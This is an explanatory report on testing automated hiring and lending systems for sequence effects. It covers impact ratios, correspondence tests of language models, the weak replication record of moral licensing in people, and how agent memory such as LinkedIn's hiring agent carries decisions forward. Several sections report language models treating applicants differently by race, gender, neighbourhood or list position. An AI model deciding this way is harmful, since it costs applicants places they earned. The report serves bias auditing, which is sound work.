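# Testing automated hiring and lending decisions for sequence effects

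## What a bias audit tests and what a sequence test adds

An automated decision system is software that employers and lenders use to score, rank, accept or reject applicants, or to recommend that a person do so. A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions differ between groups in ways that law or policy forbids. Auditors usually test cases one at a time or add up the decisions over a period, and both methods ignore the order of the decisions. A sequence test checks whether a system's history, meaning the decisions it has just made, changes its next decision. The concern is that a system may become more likely to discriminate against an applicant just after it has decided fairly.

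Automated hiring and lending systems are now common. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) write in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from one vendor, Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in the Reasons* that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside suppliers for tools that classify documents, underwrite loans or score risk, so a quirk in one product can affect the customers of many lenders.

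### Comparing selection rates

New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines the measures used. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision, such as an interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. If a tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

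The usual test for these ratios is a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In the 2024 edition of its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, or an impact ratio under 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In New York's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The calculation is useful whatever its legal standing, but the guidelines may not last. The US Office of Personnel Management notes that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful, and Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To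 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them.

When numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. New York also lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling makes the estimate steadier, but it also mixes decisions that the system made in very different circumstances. The order of the decisions doesn't affect selection rates or impact ratios, so shuffling a year of decisions would leave them all unchanged.

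### Sending matched applications

A difference in selection rates does not prove that a system treats groups differently, because the groups may have submitted different applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 is a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text that responds to written instructions. When selection required a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. When it required at least a 4, White applicants were selected at higher rates, and when it required at least a 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise and could not separate bias in the model from real differences among the applicants.

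A correspondence test avoids this problem. The tester makes copies of one application that differ only in a name or another signal of group membership, then compares the responses. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

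If both copies in a pair get the same answer, the pair carries no information about a gap, so the tester counts only the pairs with different answers. Gao and colleagues gave each of their models 24,024 pairs of job applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The tester then uses McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain a difference this large. The statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts. Here it is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

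Gaebler and colleagues also ran a correspondence test on their Texas applicants, with eight models and eight versions of each file. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. But a test that changes names and pronouns can only detect a response to them. When the researchers removed names and pronouns, the impact ratios for GPT-3.5 barely changed, and a separate statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. A system can therefore pass a name test and still penalise a group through its members' job histories or way of speaking.

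### What isolated tests found in 2026

An isolated test presents each case on its own, without earlier decisions. Several research teams ran such tests on language models in 2026 and got conflicting results.

Of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Agarwal and colleagues tested the same model on mortgage applications, where it showed the largest gap of four models, this time against minority neighbourhoods. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a copy of each with the details of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, the Llama model denied 54.7%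 of the originals and 34.0% of the copies, a gap of 20.6 points before rounding. Two of the other three models also denied the originals more often, and the fourth showed almost no gap.

The hiring team changed a name, while the mortgage team changed a neighbourhood's stated minority share along with its relative income. They matched relative income only to within 10 percentage points, so it may explain a little of the mortgage gap. Still, nobody could have predicted the mortgage result from the hiring result, even for the same model.

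Results for gender also vary. Most of the newer models in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues advanced women slightly more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. The male versions received higher average estimates in every combination of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from adjectives like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Differences by race were less consistent.

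The newest models look less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, also found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs.

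Both teams also found that the models responded to factors unrelated to merit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a position. This is an order effect, a change in a decision caused by where a case stands in a list or queue. The standardised effect was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, although the data could not establish that it was reliably larger. Ul Haq and colleagues ran identical CVs seven times, and on average 18% of the top-five shortlist changed for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna. An auditor who sees a decision change after a particular history has to rule out this kind of noise before attributing the change to that history.

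Context can even reverse a gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the open-weight models it covers, which anyone can download and run, inclusive wording in a job advertisement tipped decisions towards non-White candidates, and wording about "cultural fit" tipped them the other way. A list of earlier decisions in the same prompt might also tip decisions. The finding is only a reason to test for that effect, and a test that presents every case alone cannot show whether it exists.

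### A fair total with an unfair sequence inside it

Suppose a system decides on 1,000 applicants one after another, in random order. Group A has 600 of them and group B has 400. The system selects half of each group, so both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. An auditor who compares selection rates would find nothing wrong.

A sequence test sorts the same decisions by what came immediately before each one. The system selected a group B applicant 200 times. Since the order is random and group B makes up 40% of the queue, about 80 of those selections were followed by another group B applicant. The system selected 24 of these 80 applicants (30%), compared with 176 of the other 320 group B applicants (55%). Group A's selection rate was 50% whatever came before.

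| Position in the queue | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after a selected group B applicant | 60 of 120 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Anywhere else | 240 of 480 (50%) | 176 of 320 (55%) | 1.1 |
| All applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.0 |

Directly after a selection from group B, the group's impact ratio is 0.6, well under four-fifths. In all other positions, group B has the highest selection rate and group A's impact ratio is 0.91. The two differences cancel in group B's overall selection rate, which is a weighted average: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50%. Positions directly after a group B selection are only a fifth of the total, so a modest advantage in the rest makes up for them. Even if the system had rejected all 80 applicants in these positions, selecting 62.5% of the other 320 would have kept the impact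 ratio at 1.0.

Pooling more decisions would not help, because the ratio would stay at 1.0 for as long as the behaviour lasted. A correspondence test could also mislead, because each test application arrives with no selected group B applicant before it. If the system treats that empty history like any other, the tester will measure 55% for group B against 50% for group A and report that the system favours group B.

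Some applicants are worse off even though the totals balance. At the group's average rate, 40 of the 80 applicants would have gone through instead of 24, so 16 people lost a place because of who came before them. Another 16 members of group B gained one.

Because the order was random, the 80 applicants should be about as well qualified, on average, as the other 320, so weaker applications are an unlikely explanation for the drop. Chance is also unlikely, because if history made no difference, a gap of 25 points or more between sets of 80 and 320 applicants would turn up roughly once in 16,000 tries. That figure holds only if the auditor chose the comparison in advance. An auditor who tests dozens of possible histories will eventually find an alarming ratio, even in a system with no sequence effect.

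### Three separate questions

An auditor who finds a pattern like this can easily confuse three questions. The most basic is whether history changes decisions at all. A change in a decision caused by its history is a sequence effect, and it need not involve groups. For example, if a system becomes stricter after every acceptance, so that the selection rate drops from 50% to 40% for everyone, it has a sequence effect, but its impact ratio is 1.0 at every point. Applicants might fairly object that their chances depend on where they happen to fall in the queue, but an audit for group bias would find no disparity.

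A sequence effect is group-specific if the history changes the gap between groups. The auditor measures it by subtracting the gap without that history from the gap with it. In the example, group A leads by 20 points directly after a selection from group B and trails by 5 points elsewhere, so the history shifts the gap by 25 points against group B. The result can depend on whether the auditor compares the groups' rates by difference or by ratio. Suppose another history lowers group A's rate from 50% to 30% and group B's from 40% to 20%. The gap stays at 10 points, but the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results.

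A wider gap against the disadvantaged group after a fair history is a licensing pattern, whatever the cause, and a narrower gap is a consistency pattern. The 1,000-applicant example shows a licensing pattern if group B is disadvantaged and selecting one of its members counts as a fair history.

A sequence effect in an automated system may not have the same cause as moral licensing in people. In 2001, the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller drew on several experiments to propose the moral credential effect, in which people who have acted without prejudice tend to express or act on prejudice more freely afterwards because they feel they have shown that they are not prejudiced. A system can produce the same pattern without a self-image. For example, software might add a bonus to the scores of group B applicants until it selects one, then remove the bonus, so that the next group B applicant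 does worse. A language model whose prompt still contains its last answer might tend to avoid giving similar applicants the same answer twice in a row. Either system's decision records could look exactly like those of a recruiter who feels freer to discriminate after making one fair decision.

The pattern alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause. An auditor can report a group-specific sequence effect without knowing the cause, and knowing it does not help a rejected applicant. The cause matters to whoever has to repair the system, because deleting the bonus rule would fix the scoring software but not the language model. Finding the cause requires inspecting the system or changing one part at a time. Calling the pattern moral licensing also requires a clear account of what moral licensing looks like in people and good evidence that people show it.

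## The moral credential effect in people and how well it replicates

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported the first evidence for the moral credential effect, from three experiments on Princeton students. Psychologists now treat the effect as one case of moral licensing, the broader idea that any good deed makes people more willing to do something questionable afterwards. More than a hundred experiments on moral licensing have followed. The larger replications have found a small effect, no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

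### The Princeton experiments

In the first study, an experimenter approached 202 students on campus with an anonymous two-page survey. One group judged five statements about "most women" right or wrong, such as that most women are not really smart. Another judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject outright. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 statements and the second 2.49. A third group skipped the statements. Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with contractors, and rated whether the job suited one sex better, from 1 (much better for women) to 7 (much better for men), with 4 as neutral.

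Men who had faced the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had faced the milder ones and 4.6 for men who had seen none. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in all three groups. Monin and Miller had not predicted a difference between men and women. They suggested the blatant statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them, and some women had complained. To check whether merely reading sexist claims could explain the men's answers, they had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting any. These men showed no effect.

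The second study comes closest to a sequence of hiring decisions. Each of 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was plainly the best, with the highest grades and a degree from a prestigious university, and 83% chose that person. This applicant was a White woman for some students, a Black man for others and a White man for the rest. The other four applicants were always White men. Half the students then answered the cement company question. The other half imagined being the police chief of a small town where officers told racist jokes and the last Black patrolman had quit, and said whether a vacancy suited one ethnicity better.

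Students with a female or Black star applicant averaged 4.8 on the second question, and the control group averaged 4.4. The effect was about the same for sex and race, and this time women showed it too. When Monin and Miller dropped the 22 students who had not chosen the star applicant, the averages were 4.9 and 4.3.

The first choice was weak evidence of fairness, since anyone who wanted a good consultant would have made it. Monin and Miller compare it to tokenism, in which an organisation points to a few minority employees as proof that it treats everyone equally. The second answer was also weak evidence of prejudice. The students gave an opinion about a job without rejecting anyone, the scenario was written to supply a respectable reason for preferring a man or a White officer, and their opinions shifted by less than half a point.

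The study cannot clearly separate students who felt they had proved their fairness from students who wanted to even things up after choosing a woman or a Black man. Monin and Miller reject the second explanation partly because the control group, who had chosen a White man, did not go on to favour women. But the control group had only White men to choose from, so they had expressed no preference between groups and had nothing to even up.

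In their third study, Monin and Miller varied whether the same experimenter saw both sets of answers. They analysed the answers of 30 students, all of whom did the consulting task and then the police task. One group had a Black star applicant in the consulting task and gave both sets of answers to the same experimenter. They averaged 4.9 on the police task, against 4.2 for a control group with a White star. A third group chose the Black star for one experimenter and then received the police task from a second. These students believed that the second experimenter would never see their first answers, yet they averaged 4.8. If credentials worked only by impressing the person who reads the second answer, this group's average should have been close to the control group's. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves.

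The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the reported statistics imply that only nine students were in the group with two experimenters. The main test also combined both groups with credentials and compared them with the controls, and the paper gives no separate test for those nine. The basic effect has firmer support. Monin and Miller gave the race version of the second study to 191 more students and found the effect again, with no sign that it depended on people's motives for avoiding prejudice.

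In 2009, Daniel Effron, Jessica Cameron and Monin tested the effect with a real political choice in *Endorsing Obama Licenses Favoring Whites*. People who had just had a chance to endorse Barack Obama for president were more willing to describe a job as better suited to Whites. Endorsing a White Democrat or seeing Obama's photograph without a chance to endorse him did not have this effect, so thinking about politics or race probably doesn't explain it. In the last of their three studies, people divided money between an organisation serving White people and one serving Black people. Only people who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice gave more to the organisation serving White people after endorsing Obama.

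A later experiment on gender by Giurge and co-authors, cited in *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), did not find the effect. Democrats could endorse a female Democrat over male candidates, but doing so did not make them favour men for a stereotypically masculine job.

### Why a good deed might license a bad one

On Monin and Miller's self-image account, people hold back opinions that might make them look prejudiced in their own eyes. Acting fairly removes a reason to hide an existing preference for a White applicant, but doesn't create that preference.

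On the reputation account, people are concerned with how others see them. Someone who has shown colleagues that he is fair can expect them to judge his next decision kindly, so he can be a little less careful. People seem to plan for this. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) found that people who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first tried to establish that they were not racist. That fits either account, since people may want to reassure themselves as well as others. It also makes any record of human decisions harder to interpret, because a recruiter who already means to reject one applicant may treat an earlier one well for that reason.

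Researchers also disagree about how the licence works. One explanation is moral credentials, where a good deed changes how people interpret a later act. If a manager has just hired a woman, choosing a man looks like a judgement about the job rather than sexism. The other is moral credits, where the good deed makes up for a later act that everybody still recognises as bad. Xiao and colleagues compare credits to carbon offsets, which balance the account on paper but leave the pollution as harmful as before.

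The two mechanisms should produce different patterns in a series of decisions. Credentials should matter most when the later act is ambiguous and concerns the same kind of prejudice, and the idea doesn't imply that using them once wears them out. Credits should work across unrelated matters and run out as they are used. A recruiter relying on credits might favour a man once, then return to her usual way of deciding until she had done something good again.

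The evidence does not favour either account. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined the results of 115 licensing experiments. The effect was no larger when both acts belonged to the same domain or when the second act was ambiguous. The ambiguity result is some evidence against the credential account. However, coders judged how ambiguous each act was, and participants may have seen it differently.

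It can be hard to say whether a licensed act is wrong. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Dutton sent couples in which the man wore a turtleneck to restaurants that required ties. Staff seated Black couples nearly twice as often as White couples, presumably because they feared looking racist. But as Xiao and colleagues describe the study, staff were more likely to turn a Black couple away if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason, so the earlier refusal licensed them to enforce the rule equally.

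Much of social psychology predicts the opposite of licensing. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who agree to a small request, such as a short telephone survey, become more likely to agree to a large one, such as a two-hour inspection of their home. They come to see themselves as helpful and want to keep acting that way. By the same logic, a recruiter who has just chosen a woman on merit should think of herself as fair and treat the next woman fairly too. Psychologists call this moral consistency.

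Monin and Miller tried to reconcile the two. Refusing a large request would make an earlier agreement to a small one look shallow, so people feel bound by it. But saying that a cement job suits a man does not contradict an earlier choice of a woman for a consulting job, and that choice makes the later opinion look innocent. They therefore expected a fair act to restrain people when the next act would be plainly prejudiced, and to free them only when it was open to interpretation. The ambiguity result from Rotella and colleagues counts against this prediction too.

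Researchers have proposed other factors that determine whether a good deed leads to licensing or consistency. *Moral Licensing*, a 2024 set of slides by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, lists several, including that good deeds lead to consistency if they require a sacrifice and to licensing if they don't. Another proposal is that remembering a particular good action licenses people, while thinking of themselves as good people keeps them consistent. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) tested this proposal across 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found no support for it. Nobody can yet predict which way a given fair act will push people, so a test that looks only for licensing could miss an effect in the opposite direction.

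### How the average effect shrank

Blanken and colleagues were the first to estimate the average size of the effect. Across the 91 studies they analyzed, with 7,397 participants, Cohen's *d* was 0.31. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who had done a good deed then behaved worse than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Monin and Miller's second study had a *d* of 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.79.

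The studies that Blanken and colleagues collected had about 80 participants each. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 needs about 330, split between two groups. When most studies are too small to detect an effect reliably, those that reach statistical significance tend to have overestimated it by luck, and journals prefer significant results. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. In the collection that Rotella and colleagues assembled ten years later, the average effect was 0.26 for published results and 0.02 for unpublished ones. They used Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d* but corrects for small samples.

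In 2019 Kuper and Bott used two methods to try to correct the earlier averages for this publication bias. The first, PET-PEESE, checks whether less precise studies report larger effects and extends that trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. It gave a *d* of −0.05, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.16, so the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The second, a selection model, estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts the average for this. It gave a *d* of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The methods make different assumptions about how bias arises, and the data do not show which assumptions are right.

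A larger meta-analysis by Ferguson and co-authors (2024) covered both licensing and consistency. Rotella and colleagues report its estimate for licensing as a *g* of 0.11. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and hardly any licensing experiment has come close to that size.

All these averages combine experiments on hiring with experiments on cheating, charity and green shopping. Before correcting for publication bias, Rotella and colleagues found an average *g* of 0.21 across 28 results from experiments on discrimination, the same as their uncorrected average for all experiments.

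### Running the experiments again

A direct replication avoids selective publication if the researchers commit to their methods in advance and report whatever they find. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about 20 university sites and with an online panel, included such a replication of the first study from 2001. Ebersole et al. (2016) gave 3,134 people either the "most women" or the "some women" statements, then asked them the cement company question.

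The Many Labs 3 team had planned to test whether the effect differs between men and women, as it had in 2001. They found no difference (*p* = 0.985). Averaged over both sexes, people who had faced the blatant statements favoured a man slightly more. Xiao and colleagues put this effect at a *d* of 0.14, compared with 0.87 for the men in the original study. Donnelly and colleagues count Many Labs 3 as a successful replication with a smaller effect, but that is generous because the team added the overall comparison after seeing the results. Still, with so many people, a difference of this size is very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001).

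The replication also left out the group that saw no statements, so we can't tell whether rejecting blatant sexism made people less careful or agreeing with milder sexism made them more careful. Psychologists call the second possibility moral cleansing, meaning that people behave better to make up for something bad they did. It would produce the same gap without any licensing.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the second study, which featured the star applicant, on an American online panel. They settled the design and analysis before collecting data, and a journal platform reviewed the plan. After exclusions, they had 932 participants, some in extra groups that tested new hypotheses. The original comparisons for sex and for race each included 66 students, while the new ones each included roughly 300 people.

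They found almost no effect for race. People who had been able to choose a Black star applicant rated the police job 5.00 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 in the control group. *d* was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom the analysis included. With everyone included, the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.30, which rules out the original estimate of 0.44 but not a small effect.

For gender, the effect reversed. People whose star applicant was a woman rated the cement job at 4.73, closer to neutral than the control group's 5.10. (These averages, like the ones for race, leave out the few people who preferred a woman or a Black officer.) The effect size, *d*, was between −0.38 and −0.50, about as large as the original effect but in the direction that moral consistency predicts. In the editorial verdict *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, Chambers (2024) called the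 outcome a "resounding non-replication".

The control groups make it unlikely that Americans have become less prejudiced since 2001 and no longer have much of a preference to hide. Even without credentials, participants in the replication leaned further towards the traditional choice than those in the original study. Their average preference was 5.06 for men and 4.59 for Whites, compared with 4.4 across both scenarios in the original.

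Štěpán Bahník, who reviewed the paper, suggested a better explanation. In 2001 students may have felt that they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex or his race. By 2023, when Xiao and colleagues collected their data, people may have felt that they were choosing the applicant because of sex or race. The choices offer some support for this, since the star applicant had identical qualifications in every version, but 75% of people chose the White man, 83% the Black man and 86% the White woman. Anyone who worried about having favoured a woman for being a woman might then have insisted that sex should not matter for the next job. That could explain the reversal, although Xiao and colleagues had no data to test it directly.

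At the end, the researchers asked participants how racist or sexist it would be to hire each applicant. Participants judged that someone who hired the Black star applicant was less likely to be racist, and someone who hired the female star applicant less likely to be sexist. So they recognised the choice as a sign of fairness when asked about it. But they may not have thought about this while choosing, in which case the choice is unlikely to have reassured them that they were fair.

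Donnelly and colleagues drew on a wider set of studies, starting from 224 articles on licensing. They identified about 110 experiments that could run online and sampled from these at random. Each of 22 doctoral students reran one experiment, with two and a half times the original number of participants and a preregistered plan. The totals exclude one experiment because its materials had changed meaning over time. The rest produced 25 findings, since some experiments tested two effects.

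| Outcome | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8% is two of the 25 findings, and one of those was only marginally significant. If good deeds had no effect, an average of about 0.6 of the 25 findings would still be significant in each direction by chance. Chance could therefore explain the one clear case of licensing, but it is unlikely to explain the five cases of consistency, all of which concerned charity or the environment. The sample also included experiments on hiring and racial bias, including one in which people endorsed Obama before a hiring decision, but none of these is among the significant results for licensing or consistency.

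The same slides help explain why the original literature was so positive. The typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one found in its replication. When a field is full of such studies, its published results will include some true effects, many exaggerated ones and some that do not exist, and readers cannot tell which are which from those results alone.

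### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella and colleagues suggest how licensing could be real despite the failed replications. Early experiments took place in laboratories, often in front of an experimenter, while most recent ones run online, where participants sit alone. If people relax their standards because they have built up a good reputation with someone, the effect should disappear when there is nobody to impress, which would explain why the replications failed.

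To check this, two coders read the methods of each experiment and recorded whether anyone could observe the participants. Explicit observation meant that another person watched them or they knew someone would see their answers. The middle category covered people in a shared room, such as a classroom, whose answers nobody directly observed. Thirty-five studies gave too little information to code. The team then estimated the average effect in each category, first without correcting for publication bias and then with a method that averages over 36 statistical models, most of which correct for it.

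| Observation | Results | Participants | *g*, uncorrected | *g*, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

After correction, licensing survives only under explicit observation. The strength of the evidence is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with an effect and models without one. For observed participants it was 9.14, or about nine to one in favour of licensing. For unobserved participants it was 0.11, about nine to one against. (The paper's running text gives a weaker 0.36 for the unobserved group, or less than three to one against. The abstract and the summary table both use 0.11.)

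The estimate of 0.51 is based on 11 results with about 50 participants each, and studies this small have produced misleading results in this field before. So few results also provide little data for correcting publication bias. The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79, or from no effect to a large one. When the researchers changed their model's starting assumptions in six ways, the estimate fell to between 0.22 and 0.47, and in one case the evidence no longer favoured an effect.

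A more basic weakness of comparing across studies is that the experiments were not randomly assigned to have an observer. Those with one may also have used different tasks, recruited different people or come from laboratories with different practices, and there were too few to examine such combinations. Rotella and colleagues found that explicit observation still predicted larger effects after they adjusted for publication status and for whether the study ran online. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that only a large experiment could establish the cause.

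Observation does not explain every failed replication either. Xiao and colleagues point out that a missing audience might weaken licensing for both race and gender, but it should not eliminate the effect for one and sizeably reverse it for the other. They also measured how much each participant generally cared about reputation, and credentials had no greater effect on those who cared more. But this general concern is a personality trait and may matter less than having someone in the room. Bahník and Marek Vranka had already tested for licensing in a 2022 laboratory study, using a bribe-taking task, and found no evidence of it.

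The observation result can be reconciled with Monin and Miller's third study, in which students showed licensing in front of an experimenter who knew nothing about their earlier choice. Those students still had an audience, because the second experimenter handed them a questionnaire and would read what they wrote. Monin and Miller compared an audience that knew about the earlier choice with one that did not, while Rotella and colleagues compared having an audience with having none. Licensing could therefore require an observer without requiring that the observer know about the good deed.

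Self-image could still play a part in that case. People have more reason to hide an awkward opinion when somebody will read it. A student who has just chosen a Black applicant may feel confident that she is not racist, and so worry less about what the reader will think. A person answering privately has less to worry about, so a credential would have less effect. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but neither team tested it.

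Rotella and colleagues favor the explanation that people license themselves because they have earned a reputation with a particular observer. They warn experimenters to keep the same observer throughout, since a new one may require a new reputation. If this explanation is right, the students who met a second experimenter should have been as careful as the control group. They were less careful, which counts against it, but there were only nine of them.

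One experiment could test both ideas. It would randomly assign people to answer alone, in front of someone who had seen their first choice, or in front of someone who had not, and would give half the people in each condition a chance to earn credentials. If the licensing effect is 0.51 with an observer and zero without one, testing about 720 people in person, 120 in each of the six groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two conditions with those effects. If the effect with an observer is closer to 0.22, each group would need about 650 people.

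Whether reputation drives licensing matters more in practice for human recruiters than for software. If it does, recruiters whose managers or colleagues see each decision are most at risk, and closer supervision could make the problem worse. A language model might have learned the pattern from human writing, but the human evidence gives little reason to expect licensing rather than consistency.

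## Finding where a system carries one decision into the next

Software can react to an earlier decision only if some trace of it reaches the later one. An auditor therefore starts by looking for state, which is anything a system keeps from earlier cases that can affect a later one. After listing every form of state, the auditor knows which sequences of earlier cases are worth testing, and sometimes finds that there is nothing to test.

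### When nothing carries over

The simplest case is a fixed model that scores one file at a time. Suppose a credit model starts at 500 points, adds 2 for each year in the current job and subtracts 40 for each missed payment. An applicant with ten years in the job and one missed payment scores 480 whether the lender has just approved a hundred people or refused them, so the model cannot show a sequence effect. It may still discriminate, for example if one group changes jobs more often, and testers can check for that with isolated tests.

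A language model on its own is similar, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same while people use it. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the same text, weights and arithmetic always give the same probabilities for the next word. Many applications then use those probabilities to pick the word at random, so answers vary, but earlier applicants don't cause that variation.

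A sequence effect becomes possible once something around the model keeps state. Hydari and Iqbal write the state of an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, as

*S*ᵣ = (*G*, *C*ᵣ, *M*ᵣ, Toolsᵣ, *E*ᵣ)

Here *r* counts the steps, *G* is the user's goal, *C* is the conversation so far, *M* is memory and retrieved documents, Tools are the functions the agent can call, and *E* is everything outside the agent, such as databases and the clock. After each step, the software updates the state with the model's output, the agent's actions and their results. If the step was a decision about one applicant and the updated state retains any trace of that decision, the system assesses the next applicant from a slightly different state.

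| Where to look | What the system keeps | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Earlier files and answers | Until the chat ends or the software trims it | The operator; the user sees part of it |
| Agent memory | Past choices and inferred preferences | Months, and perhaps longer for inferences | The vendor; the recruiter sees part of it |
| Cut-offs, budgets, places | Running totals | A day, a month or one vacancy | The lender or employer |
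| Group-balancing rules | A count of people chosen from each group | Usually one shortlist | Whoever set up the rule |
| Retraining | Changed model weights | Until the next version, and possibly beyond | The developer |

### Conversations and memory files

A language model keeps nothing between requests. It seems to remember a conversation because the application resends the whole conversation each time. If a recruiter pastes thirty CVs into one chat, one at a time, the model processes the last CV together with the previous 29 and its verdicts on them. Several experiments have measured how such a history affects the next answer. The recruiter can scroll up and read most of the history, but the screen doesn't show hidden instructions or the point at which the software drops or summarises old messages to save space.

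Memory files persist after a conversation ends. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, an agent that finds, assesses and contacts candidates for recruiters, draws on a store of each recruiter's past projects. InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026) presents this memory as a remedy for "statelessness", so the developers set out to remove a property that would make the system easy to audit.

*Hierarchical Long-Term Semantic Memory for LinkedIn's Hiring Agent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's memory as a tree, with hiring projects at the bottom, recruiters above them and employers at the top. A language model summarises each project, including how the recruiter dealt with its candidates, and then combines those summaries at the higher levels. New interactions should reach the memory within minutes. A query made for one recruiter can read only that recruiter's branch.

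In an interview for Stack Overflow's *Inside LinkedIn's cognitive memory agent for agentic personalization* (2026), Praveen Bodigutla, who leads the memory work, said recruiters at the same company can share memory where the rules allow it, so that a new recruiter starts with a blueprint of the company's priorities. One recruiter's decisions could then affect another recruiter's candidates. Bodigutla also said the system might purge old records after, for example, six months or a year, because the long-term memory already holds a synthesis of them. Deleting the records may therefore leave the conclusions drawn from them in place. A control that lets recruiters tell the system to forget a preference was still being developed in August 2026.

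A system's wrong inference about a person can be harder to remove than an error in that person's records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "memory bias" for when an agent infers something about a person once, such as "likely low income", and applies it in every later interaction. The inference isn't in any original record, so a request to correct the records doesn't remove it.

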